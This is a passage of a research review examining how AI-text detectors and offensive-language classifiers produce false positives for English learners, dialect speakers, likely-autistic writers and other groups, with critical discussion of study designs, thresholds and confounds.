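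Predictability could still be involved, because a detector may have its own internal measure of it. Smirnov found that one trained detector's scores closely tracked a measure of predictability taken from inside the detector, but had no significant relation to perplexity under GPT-2 once the texts were of equal length. Nobody has done this analysis on Plagramme, whose workings are private. The Czech study establishes that the same product can show a large gap on one pair of collections and none on another, so "non-native writers" is too broad a category for a general claim.

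### American school essays

In a much larger study, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Students still learning English wrote 10,664 of them, and most of the essays by learners and native speakers came from the same collections.

For each detector, the study fitted a regression that predicted the detector's errors from the student's gender, race, learner status and economic disadvantage, along with the essay's perplexity and length. It counted an effect as meaningful if it was statistically significant and contributed at least 5% of the regression's explanatory power. Of the 64 effects (four student attributes for each of 16 detectors), 12 met both criteria. Four of the 12 concerned learner status, and in all four the detector was more likely to flag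 learners' essays.

The raw gaps were mostly small. Twelve of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays higher scores on average, but for nine of them the gap was below 0.05. The other three, with gaps between 0.14 and 0.18, were poor detectors. In a separate test on similar essays, their AUCs were 0.67, 0.48 and 0.26, where guessing would score 0.5. The best detector in the study, Desklib, had an AUC of 0.994 and a gap of 0.001. Across all 16, the better detectors tended to be less biased.

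Stowe and colleagues controlled for perplexity, so their regressions test whether a detector treats learners differently from native speakers whose essays are equally predictable. If learners' style affects a detector by making their essays more predictable, the control removes part of the effect of style. The raw gaps include that part, but they also reflect differences in length and other features.

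Stowe and colleagues also split the learners by race. Seven detectors flagged essays by non-White learners significantly more often than essays by other students, while only one flagged essays by White learners significantly more often. This probably overstates the difference between the two groups, because there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, and a gap of a given size is easier to detect in a larger group. Among all students, most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag essays by Black students. These results don't isolate the effect of dialect, because the dataset records students' race but not their dialect.

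*Who Writes What* (2025) found that most of the detectors it tested gave significantly different results for writers at different levels of English and for native and second-language settings. With enough texts, though, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

### Dialect, slang and formal prose

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, compared a wider range of groups. Their benchmark has 208,166 pairs of texts, each with a human original and a version by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 that keeps the meaning and imitates the group's style. The pairs cover seven categories: demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic. Basu and colleagues ran four open detectors at their default thresholds and reported the share of human texts that each one recognised as human. The rest are false positives. These are the results for Desklib, the detector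 that did best on the school essays:

| Kind of text | Human texts flagged (FPR) | Machine versions flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| School essays, not English learners | 15% | 99% |
| School essays, English learners | 23% | 99% |
| Short messages, standard American English | 65% | 88% |
| Short messages, Singapore English | 74% | 67% |
| Short messages, African American English | 80% | 66% |
| Short messages, Gen Z slang | 88% | 40% |

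Desklib flagged African American English messages at a rate 15 percentage points higher than standard American English ones. But switching from essays to short messages raised the rate far more than switching dialects did. The dialect samples also come from different sources: the African American English from social media and the Singapore English from a collection of text messages. Topic and length may therefore account for some of the differences between them.

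In the last three rows, Desklib flagged human texts more often than machine ones. It had lost the ability to detect machine text at all, rather than becoming too strict about dialect while otherwise still working, and a new threshold would be unlikely to fix that.

Results from the other detectors also show that comparing false positive rates means little without the recall for each group. E5, a small trained detector, flagged 3% of human messages in standard American English, 29% in African American English and 65% in Singapore English. But it caught at most 9% of the machine versions in any of the three, so the gap in false positives is not enough to show a strong dialect effect. ZipPy, which measures how well a text compresses, had false positive rates of only 1% or 2% across the dialects because it flagged almost no text, human or machine.

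Basu and colleagues' essay results are easier to interpret, but they conflict with those of Stowe and colleagues. Both teams ran Desklib on essays from overlapping collections. Basu and colleagues found a gap of 8 points between English learners and other students, while Stowe and colleagues found almost none. The most likely reason is that the teams used different thresholds. Stowe and colleagues set theirs using 1,000 sample texts from a similar source, while Basu and colleagues kept the default, which flagged 15% of essays even by students who were not learning English. If so, a school could remove much of the gap by calibrating the threshold on a sample of its own students' essays.

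Smirnov's results on dialect go in the opposite direction from those of *BAID*. Smirnov trained three detectors and set their thresholds so that each caught 90% of machine text. The detectors flagged almost none of the human texts in a corpus of African American speech, a collection of mixed Hindi and English, or a set of exam essays by English learners. The three detectors flagged 5.5%, 17.6% and 43.6% of formal essays by native English-speaking students. At its default threshold, the first detector flagged 70% of those essays and a third of a sample of *New York Times* journalism. Smirnov concluded that the harm falls on formal prose, not nonstandard English.

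Smirnov and *BAID* used different detectors, thresholds and kinds of text, so both could be right about the cases they tested. Smirnov's result also fits the 2023 finding better than it first appears to, because a TOEFL essay in simple, conventional English could be as predictable as a polished native one. Together, though, these studies do not support a rule that AI-text detectors flag dialect more often.

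### Posts by likely-autistic writers

Autistic students and academics have reported being falsely accused of using AI, and some have blamed a formal or formulaic style. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this on 59,947 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. They used one post per author and tried to exclude posts about autistic relatives. They used OpenAI's 2019 detector, which was trained to recognise GPT-2 text and was also one of the seven in the 2023 study.

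The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely-autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. Post length could have explained part of this gap, since the likely-autistic writers' posts were shorter and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley dropped posts under 300 words and cut the rest to exactly 300, which left 33,216 posts. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. After adjustment for perplexity, sentence length and other features, the odds of a flag were 1.5 times as high for the likely-autistic group, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.8.

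Matching the length was worthwhile because length has confounded other comparisons too. Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. The Kazakh detector described earlier also flagged short human texts far more often than long ones.

Low perplexity doesn't explain the remaining gap of about five posts in a thousand. The likely-autistic group's posts had about the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher, and in the 300-word test perplexity did not predict which posts the detector flagged. Topic is an obvious alternative explanation, because people in forums about autism write about autism. Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is larger than the one they measured, because some writers in the general forums are autistic too. That is a fair point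 about the labels, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from style or topic.

They also tried a second free detector, which returned exactly the same scores as OpenAI's and was probably the same model under another name. A count of how many detectors share a bias could therefore include one model twice.

People can also make false accusations without relying on software. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had wrongly accused them of using AI for an assignment. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among White and Latino ones. Most of the detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested were less likely to flag Black students' essays, so teachers' suspicions may explain more of that difference than detectors do. Three expert annotators in the same study showed no significant bias, but they were right only 45% to 53% of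 the time. They also saw as few as 25 human-written texts from some groups, enough to reveal only a very large bias.

### Current commercial detectors

The commercial detectors of 2025 and 2026 produce far fewer false positives than those of 2023, at least on the writing researchers have tested. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, drawn from news articles, blog posts, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 2.4%, depending on the detector and the genre.

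Those rates make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested it on. The best thresholds for Originality.ai ranged from 0.003 for novels to 0.72 for résumés, so no single threshold would have suited every genre. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 for all genres, the rates were still low: 0.7% for GPTZero, 0.1% for Originality.ai and zero for Pangram. But at that threshold, Originality.ai missed 37% of the text by one of the four AI models in the test.

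Jabarian and Imas also tested an open detector trained on GPT-2's output, which flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on genre. These figures deserve less trust than the others. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 95% of human passages, while Chambers and Kelley, using OpenAI's detector of the same type at the same threshold, flagged fewer than 2% of Reddit posts. Differences in writing are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. One of the teams may have swapped the detector's two labels.

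Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of the same three commercial products available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), of which 16 were fiction. In the earlier test by Jabarian and Imas, Originality.ai flagged only 0.25% of excerpts from novels, but that test used an older version, a threshold chosen for novels, and only novels from before 2000.

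Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies within a text, yet GPTZero flagged none of the passages by these professional writers. A detector can evidently use perplexity without flagging everyone who writes well, which limits the theory that perplexity makes detectors flag polished prose.

Neither study reports results by group of writer. Jabarian and Imas break theirs down by genre, length and AI model, and Epoch AI by genre and AI model. Epoch AI sampled established authors, so its sample probably includes few people who are still learning English. The 99 authors contributed five passages each, but the number of authors matters more than the number of passages if a detector tends to flag particular people. A detector that flagged none of the 99 could still flag up to about 4% of such authors. If those few wrote in a similar way, they would face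 a serious problem even though the average false positive rate was close to zero.

The test of Plagramme, with a result of 23.1% on the TOEFL essays, is therefore still the closest thing to a group comparison for a current commercial product. Repeating the 2023 study with the 2026 versions of Pangram and GPTZero would take little work. New essays would make it more informative, since the old ones have been public for years and companies may have used them to train or adjust their products.

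### From a gap between groups to a cause

A detector can flag one group of writers more often than another even if it ignores style. Suppose a detector flags 10% of short texts and 2% of long ones, whoever wrote them. If three quarters of one group's texts are short and only a quarter of another's are, the detector will flag 8% of the first group's texts and 4% of the second's, entirely because of length.

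Researchers can match texts on length, as Chambers and Kelley did, but they can only match on features they know about. Al Ali and colleagues found the non-breaking spaces because they investigated a suspicious result. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) shows how much such traces can reveal. In a collection of 1,882 Russian texts, the human and machine texts came from different sources, and a classifier given only the name of each text's source separated them almost perfectly (median AUC 1.00). Two groups of writers can differ in the same way if their texts come from different websites, exams or years.

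Writing conditions also affect the score. Kirichenko had the same language models write on the same task under differently worded instructions. Changing the wording shifted the average score on all four measures of machine-likeness, three in one direction and one in the other. A student following a strict essay template may likewise get a different score from one writing freely. If schools give templates mostly to language learners, this effect will look like a bias against learners' English.

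Two groups can also have equal false positive rates even when style strongly affects the detector, because the effects of different features of a style can cancel out. For the Czech learners, the effects of vocabulary and errors on perplexity partly cancelled out. A detector that used perplexity might have the same false positive rate for the group as for other writers and still wrongly flag the group's most careful members, who make few errors but use simple words.

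For a school deciding whether to buy a detector, comparing groups of its own students may be enough. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of one group's essays and 2% of another's, it treats the groups unequally whatever the cause. Such comparisons also use real writing, unlike experiments with artificial dialect or mistakes. But the cause matters for fixing the problem. A minimum length would help if short texts cause the false positives, and a new threshold would help if one genre scores too high overall, but neither would remove a penalty for particular words or grammar. To test for such a penalty, researchers have to hold the content constant and change only the style.

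## Dialect in datasets and classifiers for offensive language

Several years before the 2023 study of AI-text detectors, researchers found that classifiers for offensive language gave very different results for different groups of writers. Most of this work concerns African American English on Twitter. Tweets don't come with a dialect label, so researchers infer the dialect from the words. They usually use a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016, which is described in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019). Blodgett's team took tweets with a US location and looked up the racial makeup of each neighbourhood in the census. The model learned which words were typical of areas with more Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. Given a new tweet, it estimates how much of the language is typical of each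 group.

Researchers then sort tweets into "black-aligned" and "white-aligned" groups, usually with a cut-off of 80%, and compare how often annotators or classifiers call each group's tweets offensive.

### Flag rates for African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) includes an example in which Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English the two sentences mean the same thing, and speakers of the dialect don't find the second one offensive.

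Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets. The first has about 25,000 tweets containing words from a crowdsourced list of hate terms. Paid annotators labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second has about 100,000 tweets, labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and abusive in the second (0.35).

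Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets. The table shows how often each classifier put a tweet in a class the annotators had not chosen.

| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, wrongly "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection, wrongly "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection, wrongly "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
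| Second collection, wrongly "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers raised more false alarms on tweets in African American English and missed fewer that annotators considered bad. This pattern occurs when a group's scores are too high for a shared threshold. The 46.3% may overstate the false positive rate because it seems to be a share of all tweets outside the "offensive" class, including those labelled hate speech. Some of the errors may therefore be cases where the classifier confused one harmful class with another.

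The first classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%), even though it misclassified at least 46.3% of the dialect tweets outside the "offensive" class. This is possible only if few dialect tweets were outside that class. Errors made up 5.7% of all dialect tweets, so at most about 12% can have been outside it, compared with 23% of the whole collection. The classifier therefore had few examples of harmless writing in the dialect to learn from.

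The search method is a likely reason. Davidson and colleagues point out that some of the listed hate terms are common in African American English, so the search collected too many tweets in the dialect, mostly ones with those terms. Such collections seem unusual. Perspective API's toxicity scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 in the first collection and 0.45 in the second, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. Some of that drop is expected, since few ordinary tweets are toxic enough to score high.

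People often quote a smaller figure from the same study, that classifiers are up to twice as likely to label African American English offensive. It comes from a test on ordinary tweets. The first classifier gave African American English tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. These are not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were harmless. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

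Davidson and colleagues ran a similar test with simple word-based classifiers trained on five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. The classifiers assigned black-aligned tweets to every harmful class 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as white-aligned tweets, except for the racism classes, which they rarely predicted. The classifier trained on the first collection labeled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets offensive and 4.9% hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets.

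### Inferred dialect and different content

These comparisons have two weaknesses. The dialect labels are guesses, and the two groups may write about different things.

The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) says that recognising dialect from written text is contested, and prefers dialect labels from people. Using a model to label dialect also risks circularity. Blodgett's model relies on words more common in Black neighbourhoods, and a toxicity classifier may give high scores to some of the same words. If so, the tweets the model labels with the most confidence will tend to be the ones the classifier flags, and the gap will look larger than it is for the dialect as a whole.

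Sap and colleagues also examined 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their own race. The first classifier's average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white ones, a smaller gap than with inferred dialect. This gap probably understates the effect of dialect, since many African Americans don't tweet in African American English, or do so only sometimes. The researchers also checked whether any single word explained the correlations by removing all tweets that contained it and recalculating. Almost all the correlations remained, but the one with the "hateful" label in the second collection fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the n-word in the form ending in "-a", which many African Americans use among themselves without hostility.

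To account for differences in content, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, first the "-a" form of the n-word and then "bitch". They conclude that the disparities tend to persist, but their evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on the second collection called 7.4% of black-aligned tweets hateful and only 2.7% of white-aligned ones. But it called nearly all the rest abusive, so a filter that blocks both classes would have blocked almost every tweet from either group. The same is true of tweets with the n-word, and of the classifier trained on the first collection. Some gaps remained among the other classifiers. One labelled 14.7% of black-aligned tweets with the n-word sexist, compared with 10.0% of white-aligned ones.

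So these words are enough to trigger a flag in either dialect, and black-aligned tweets contain them more often, but they can't explain most of the overall gap. The n-word appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifier trained on the first collection flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets as offensive or hateful and 8.4% of white-aligned ones. Even if it flagged every tweet with either word, the two words would account for at most 3.5 points of that 13.8-point gap. The rest must come from other swear words, real differences in how much abuse the tweets contain, or harmless features of the dialect. Davidson and colleagues suspected that harmless features contributed, but they did not examine which features their classifiers used.

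### What annotators knew and believed

People also disagree about which tweets are offensive. Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators' judgements would change if they knew more about the writer. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different annotators in each. One group saw only the tweet, the second saw the tweet and its inferred dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race.

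Annotators who saw only an African American English tweet said it could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among those also shown the tweet's dialect and 30.1% among those also shown the author's likely race. Annotators said the tweet offended them personally 26.9% of the time when they saw only the tweet, 23.2% when also shown the dialect, and 18.0% when also shown the likely race. For personal offense, only the effect of race was statistically significant.

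The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know, but it doesn't show that knowing the dialect is enough to change them. The instructions for both informed groups also explained that certain words, including the "-a" form of the n-word, are considered harmless when African Americans use them. Annotators may have applied that rule. Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. A fairer test would tell one group the dialect without explaining those words.

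The experiment also doesn't show which labels are right. If the uninformed annotators misread harmless tweets, the false positive rates above are too low. But some tweets have no single right label. Davidson and colleagues ask what a moderator should do when a white user directs the "-a" form of the n-word at a Black user. The answer depends on who is speaking and to whom, and a classifier that takes only the text as input doesn't have that information.

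*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined who rates African American English as offensive. In one study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. In another, 173 Americans rated 571 posts, and more conservative annotators rated such posts as more offensive and more racist.

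This last finding has become well known, but the effect is tiny. The correlation was 0.089, so racist beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. They accounted for about a third of the variation for posts that expressed anti-Black views, but in the opposite direction, with more racist annotators finding those posts less racist. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, so hiring more Black annotators may do little by itself. Annotators who know the dialect well might still help, but the study did not record knowledge of the dialect.

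Expert annotators don't always prevent racial disparities either. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues used, and the classifier trained on it still labelled black-aligned tweets as sexist nearly twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% compared with 1.2%).

### Identity terms and reclaimed slurs

Classifiers make similar mistakes about text that isn't in a dialect. According to Davidson and colleagues, Lucas Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that Perspective API gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Words for identities were overrepresented in the toxic part of its training data, where people used "gay" as an insult, so the model learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

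In-group banter can have the same effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2021 study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran a toxicity scorer on tweets by well-known American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a way of coping with hostility, and the scorer treated these as real insults. The result reflects missed harm as much as false positives, because a white nationalist can express racist views in polite language. The study also compared whole accounts with very different content, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from any particular word.

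*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a more controlled test. It has short test sentences for 29 separate abilities that a hate speech detector should have. Some pairs of sentences use the same word for different purposes. For example, "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack, while "We fought hard for queer rights" is not.

Röttger and colleagues tested two language models trained to detect hate speech and two commercial services. The four systems wrongly flagged about 60% to 82% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, and the commercial services did worst. All four were almost perfect on harmless sentences with swear words, such as "That's a great fucking idea".

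The contents of the training data explain this contrast better than distance from ordinary text does. "We fought hard for queer rights" is a short, grammatical sentence in standard English, and it is more formal than the one with the swear word. People often swear in friendly posts, so the training data contains many harmless uses of swear words. It contains far fewer harmless uses of a slur, especially if the classifier's creators collected the data by searching for slurs. Suppose each word occurs 1,000 times in the training data, with 600 harmless uses of the swear word but only 20 of the slur. A classifier that relied on the word alone would put the chance of harm at 40% for the swear word and 98% for the slur.

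This is still an inference, since the commercial services don't publish their training data. A study of a different kind of bias gives it some support. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared dialect text with standard German that the researchers had randomly garbled to produce a similar number of tokens. The dialect text had significantly lower perplexity, so the models seem to have known the dialects rather than just treated them as noise. Familiarity with a dialect evidently doesn't prevent a model from being biased against its speakers.

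Reclaimed slurs are also difficult to test in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the suite to ten more languages, leaves them out because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. A system can therefore score well on the multilingual suite and still misclassify in-group speech.

### Commercial moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services between March and August 2024, sending about five million queries with text from four datasets. The table gives results for two of these datasets: Civil Comments, which contains longer online comments, and HateXplain, which contains short posts.

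| Service | Civil Comments: FPR | Civil Comments: recall | HateXplain: FPR | HateXplain: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 91.9% | 44.2% | 80.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 98.2% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 71.9% | 61.2% | 89.7% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 74.4% | 41.1% | 91.1% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 79.1% | 42.3% | 79.4% |

A service's false positive rate could be more than ten times as high on one collection as on the other. Perspective API's 3.3% may understate its usual rate, because the Google unit that built it also published Civil Comments. Harmless posts in HateXplain may also be harder to judge than harmless comments chosen at random, so none of these figures is an estimate for ordinary traffic.

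Two of the researchers read 928 of the false positives from HateXplain and a second collection, ToxiGen, to find out what they had in common. They attributed only 1% to 7% of each service's false positives to dialect and up to 10% to reclaimed language. Neutral statements that mentioned an identity made up 15% to 27% for every service except Perspective API, where they made up 6%. However, a type of post can have a high error rate even if it makes up a small share of the errors. If only 2% of the harmless posts were in dialect and they made up 7% of the false positives, dialect posts would be wrongly flagged more than three times as often as the average harmless post. Hartmann and colleagues don't report how many of the harmless posts were in dialect, so their audit doesn't show whether dialect raised the false positive rate.

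The audit does provide strong evidence about identity terms, because Hartmann and colleagues also changed single words in otherwise identical sentences. Replacing the word for a majority group with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white". Training data with many attacks on gay people and few on Latinos could produce this pattern, while a general bias against minority identities would not.

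Disagreement over labels affects this study too. The two readers thought that 2% to 13% of each service's supposed false positives were hateful. They marked another 9% to 17% as unsure because they couldn't judge the post or couldn't tell why the service had flagged it.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that an open toxicity model, of an older kind but still widely used, scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard English on average. This ratio is little evidence of the false positive rate without the score above which text is flagged.

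### Language models as judges of toxicity

Some moderators now ask a general language model to judge whether a text is toxic. Such a model has learned from far more dialect than the classifiers of 2019, but it may also have picked up people's attitudes to dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten language models from several parts of the world. When the writer was presented as a potential roommate, all ten linked African American English with negative adjectives more than expected, and none did so for standard English. The study did not test toxicity judgments, and a model could make these associations without producing more false positives.

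Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, took 380 English sentences about minority groups and produced versions in 60 language varieties, from Nigerian English to Moroccan Arabic, mostly with translation software and programs that apply dialect rules. Five language models then rated the toxicity of each version from 1 (neutral) to 5 (incitement or severe hate speech).

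Models differed greatly in how often they raised their ratings of sentences they had rated harmless in standard English. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the five, usually did so in fewer than 10% of cases, whatever the variety. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, raised its rating in up to 59% of cases for Sotho, a group of languages from southern Africa, and also raised many ratings for Kurdish, Finnish and Latvian. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, likewise found that signs of the speaker's ethnicity were less likely to change larger models' verdicts on whether a text was hateful. All five of Faisal and colleagues' models are now old, so GPT-4.1's results are probably a better guide to current large models than Qwen's.

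GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model across languages and dialects, but its ratings agreed least with those of human annotators. A model that rates nearly everything as mild will be consistent and raise few false alarms, but it will miss a lot of offensive language.

Most of the large changes were between languages, not between dialects of one language. In an earlier version of the study (2024), two small models that sorted sentences into three levels of toxicity were both about four points less accurate on African American English than on standard English (57.1% compared with 61.2%, and 59.4% compared with 63.5%). These figures don't show whether the extra errors were false positives or missed harm. The dialect versions were also artificial, and grammar rules don't reproduce the vocabulary, such as reclaimed slurs, that causes many of the false positives on real tweets.

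All five models tended to rate toxic sentences as less toxic when they were moved out of standard English. Ratings fell in about half of cases, and in most cases for Sotho and Kurdish. Translation might have softened some of the sentences, though two bilingual annotators who rated 100 English and 100 Bengali sentences found almost the same average toxicity in both (2.51 and 2.46). *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, which found similar weaknesses in guard models across eleven languages, cites a real case of missed harm. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta's moderation systems had failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia, while Meta's algorithms spread such posts further. This failure involved a whole moderation operation, not just a classifier, and it isn't evidence that Meta wrongly removed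 harmless posts, but it shows the danger of judging a system by false positives alone.

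## Experiments that change the style and keep the content

A paired experiment gives a monitor two versions of a text with the same content but different styles. The topic, the author and usually the length stay the same, so these factors can't explain a difference in scores, as they could if researchers compared groups of writers.

Suppose researchers run a monitor on 1,000 harmless texts and on a restyled version of each:

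| | Restyled version flagged | Restyled version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 30 | 20 |
| Original passed | 50 | 900 |

The FPR is 5% for the originals and 8% for the restyled versions. The monitor gives both versions the same verdict in 930 pairs, so the evidence about style comes from the other 70. In 50 of those it flags only the restyled version, and in 20 it flags only the original. If style had no effect, the 70 pairs would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments (McNemar's test). Comparing only the two rates would miss the 20 texts that restyling cleared, since a monitor could change its verdict on hundreds of texts and still have the same FPR.

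The method's weak point is that rewriting a text may add or remove content. If a language model does the rewriting, some of the words are the model's own, which is a serious problem when the monitor is an AI-text detector. This problem made the results for the simplified American essays in the 2023 study hard to interpret. A paired experiment also measures only the effect of one kind of rewriting. People who naturally write in the style being tested may choose other topics and words, so the monitor's FPR on their writing could be quite different.

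### Professional editing

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes by far the largest experiment of this kind. It used 135,389 documents that non-native English speakers had sent to Wordvice, a commercial editing service where one of the researchers works. Native speakers had edited each document for grammar, word choice and sentence structure. Company rules let the editors use AI only to catch mechanical errors such as faulty punctuation, so the stylistic changes should be almost entirely human. Just over half of the documents came from academic editing, and most of the rest were admission essays. In a typical document, the editor's deletions and additions totaled 17.5% of the original length in characters.

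Of these pairs, 104,752 dated from 2018 to 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period, so Park and colleagues counted any flag on either version as a false positive. They ran 13 public detectors, converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1, and used 0.5 as the threshold throughout. The table gives seven of the results.

| Detector | What it relies on | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
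|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Perplexity alone | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Perplexity compared with a baseline | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Changes in predictability along the text | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | Perplexity compared with a baseline | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | Training on the output of many models | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | Training against a paraphrasing program | 88.3% | 86.4% |
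| OpenAI's 2019 detector | Training on GPT-2's output | 93.1% | 93.9% |

The same edits made some detectors flag more manuscripts and others fewer. Per thousand manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 64 more after editing and MAGE flagged 91 fewer. Scores also changed more when the editing was heavier. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. A score based on entropy, a language model's uncertainty about each next word, fell by 0.01 in the least edited fifth and rose by 0.03 in the most edited fifth. This is good evidence that the edits caused the score changes, although the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in those changes.

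Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes text more predictable, which would raise any score based on perplexity. A trained classifier can rely on other features, and MAGE evidently treats some of what editors remove as a sign of machine writing. But trained classifiers don't all respond to editing in the same way. The one Smirnov tested gave learners' essays higher scores after light grammar correction, the opposite of MAGE's response.

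The range from 0% to 100% is a poor guide to which detector is best, because it depends heavily on how Park and colleagues converted the scores. For log-likelihood, their conversion puts the threshold at a perplexity of about 148, and the detector flags any text more predictable than that. The manuscripts' average score corresponds to a perplexity of about 21, far below the threshold. An operator who calibrated this detector on academic writing would not choose that threshold.

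Another reason to doubt the figure for OpenAI's detector is that it is close to the 95% that Jabarian and Imas reported for a detector of the same type, and their result may come from swapped labels. If Park and colleagues also swapped the labels, the true FPR was about 7%, and editing slightly lowered it.

The choice of threshold affects the changes in FPR but not the changes in score, so Park and colleagues are only partly right that it does not affect their paired comparisons. A detector that already flags 99.8% of the originals can flag almost no more of them after editing, however much their scores change. A separate breakdown in the paper gives somewhat different rates for the same period, with FPR rising from 24.7% to 30.1% for Fast-DetectGPT and falling from 21.9% to 8.9% for MAGE. Each of these changes is in the same direction as in the other breakdown. For DiVeye, whose FPR is about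 2% or less, the rate rises slightly in one breakdown and falls slightly in the other, so changes of about a percentage point deserve little weight.

Editing mattered less in documents from 2023 to 2025, where it lowered the share MAGE flagged by only 3.1 percentage points. Many authors may have polished these drafts with AI before sending them in, so some of the flags may have been correct. The study shows that style affects these detectors. But it had no machine-written manuscripts for comparison, so it can't show whether editing made MAGE more accurate or just less likely to flag any text.

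### Image prompts in five dialects

Kim and colleagues tested filters for image prompts, starting with 4,616 prompts in standard English, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful. To make the harmless ones, they had the language model GPT-5.4 expand captions of ordinary photographs into detailed prompts. They then asked GPT-5.4 to rewrite every prompt in African American English, Chicano English (a variety with influences from Spanish), Singapore English, Indian English and Jamaican English. It refused to rewrite some of the harmful prompts, so the researchers kept only those it had rewritten in all five.

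They tested three text filters: NSFW-T, a trained classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt's embedding with the embeddings of known harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety | NSFW-T: FPR | NSFW-T: recall | LatentGuard: FPR | OpenAI: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
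| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Singapore English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

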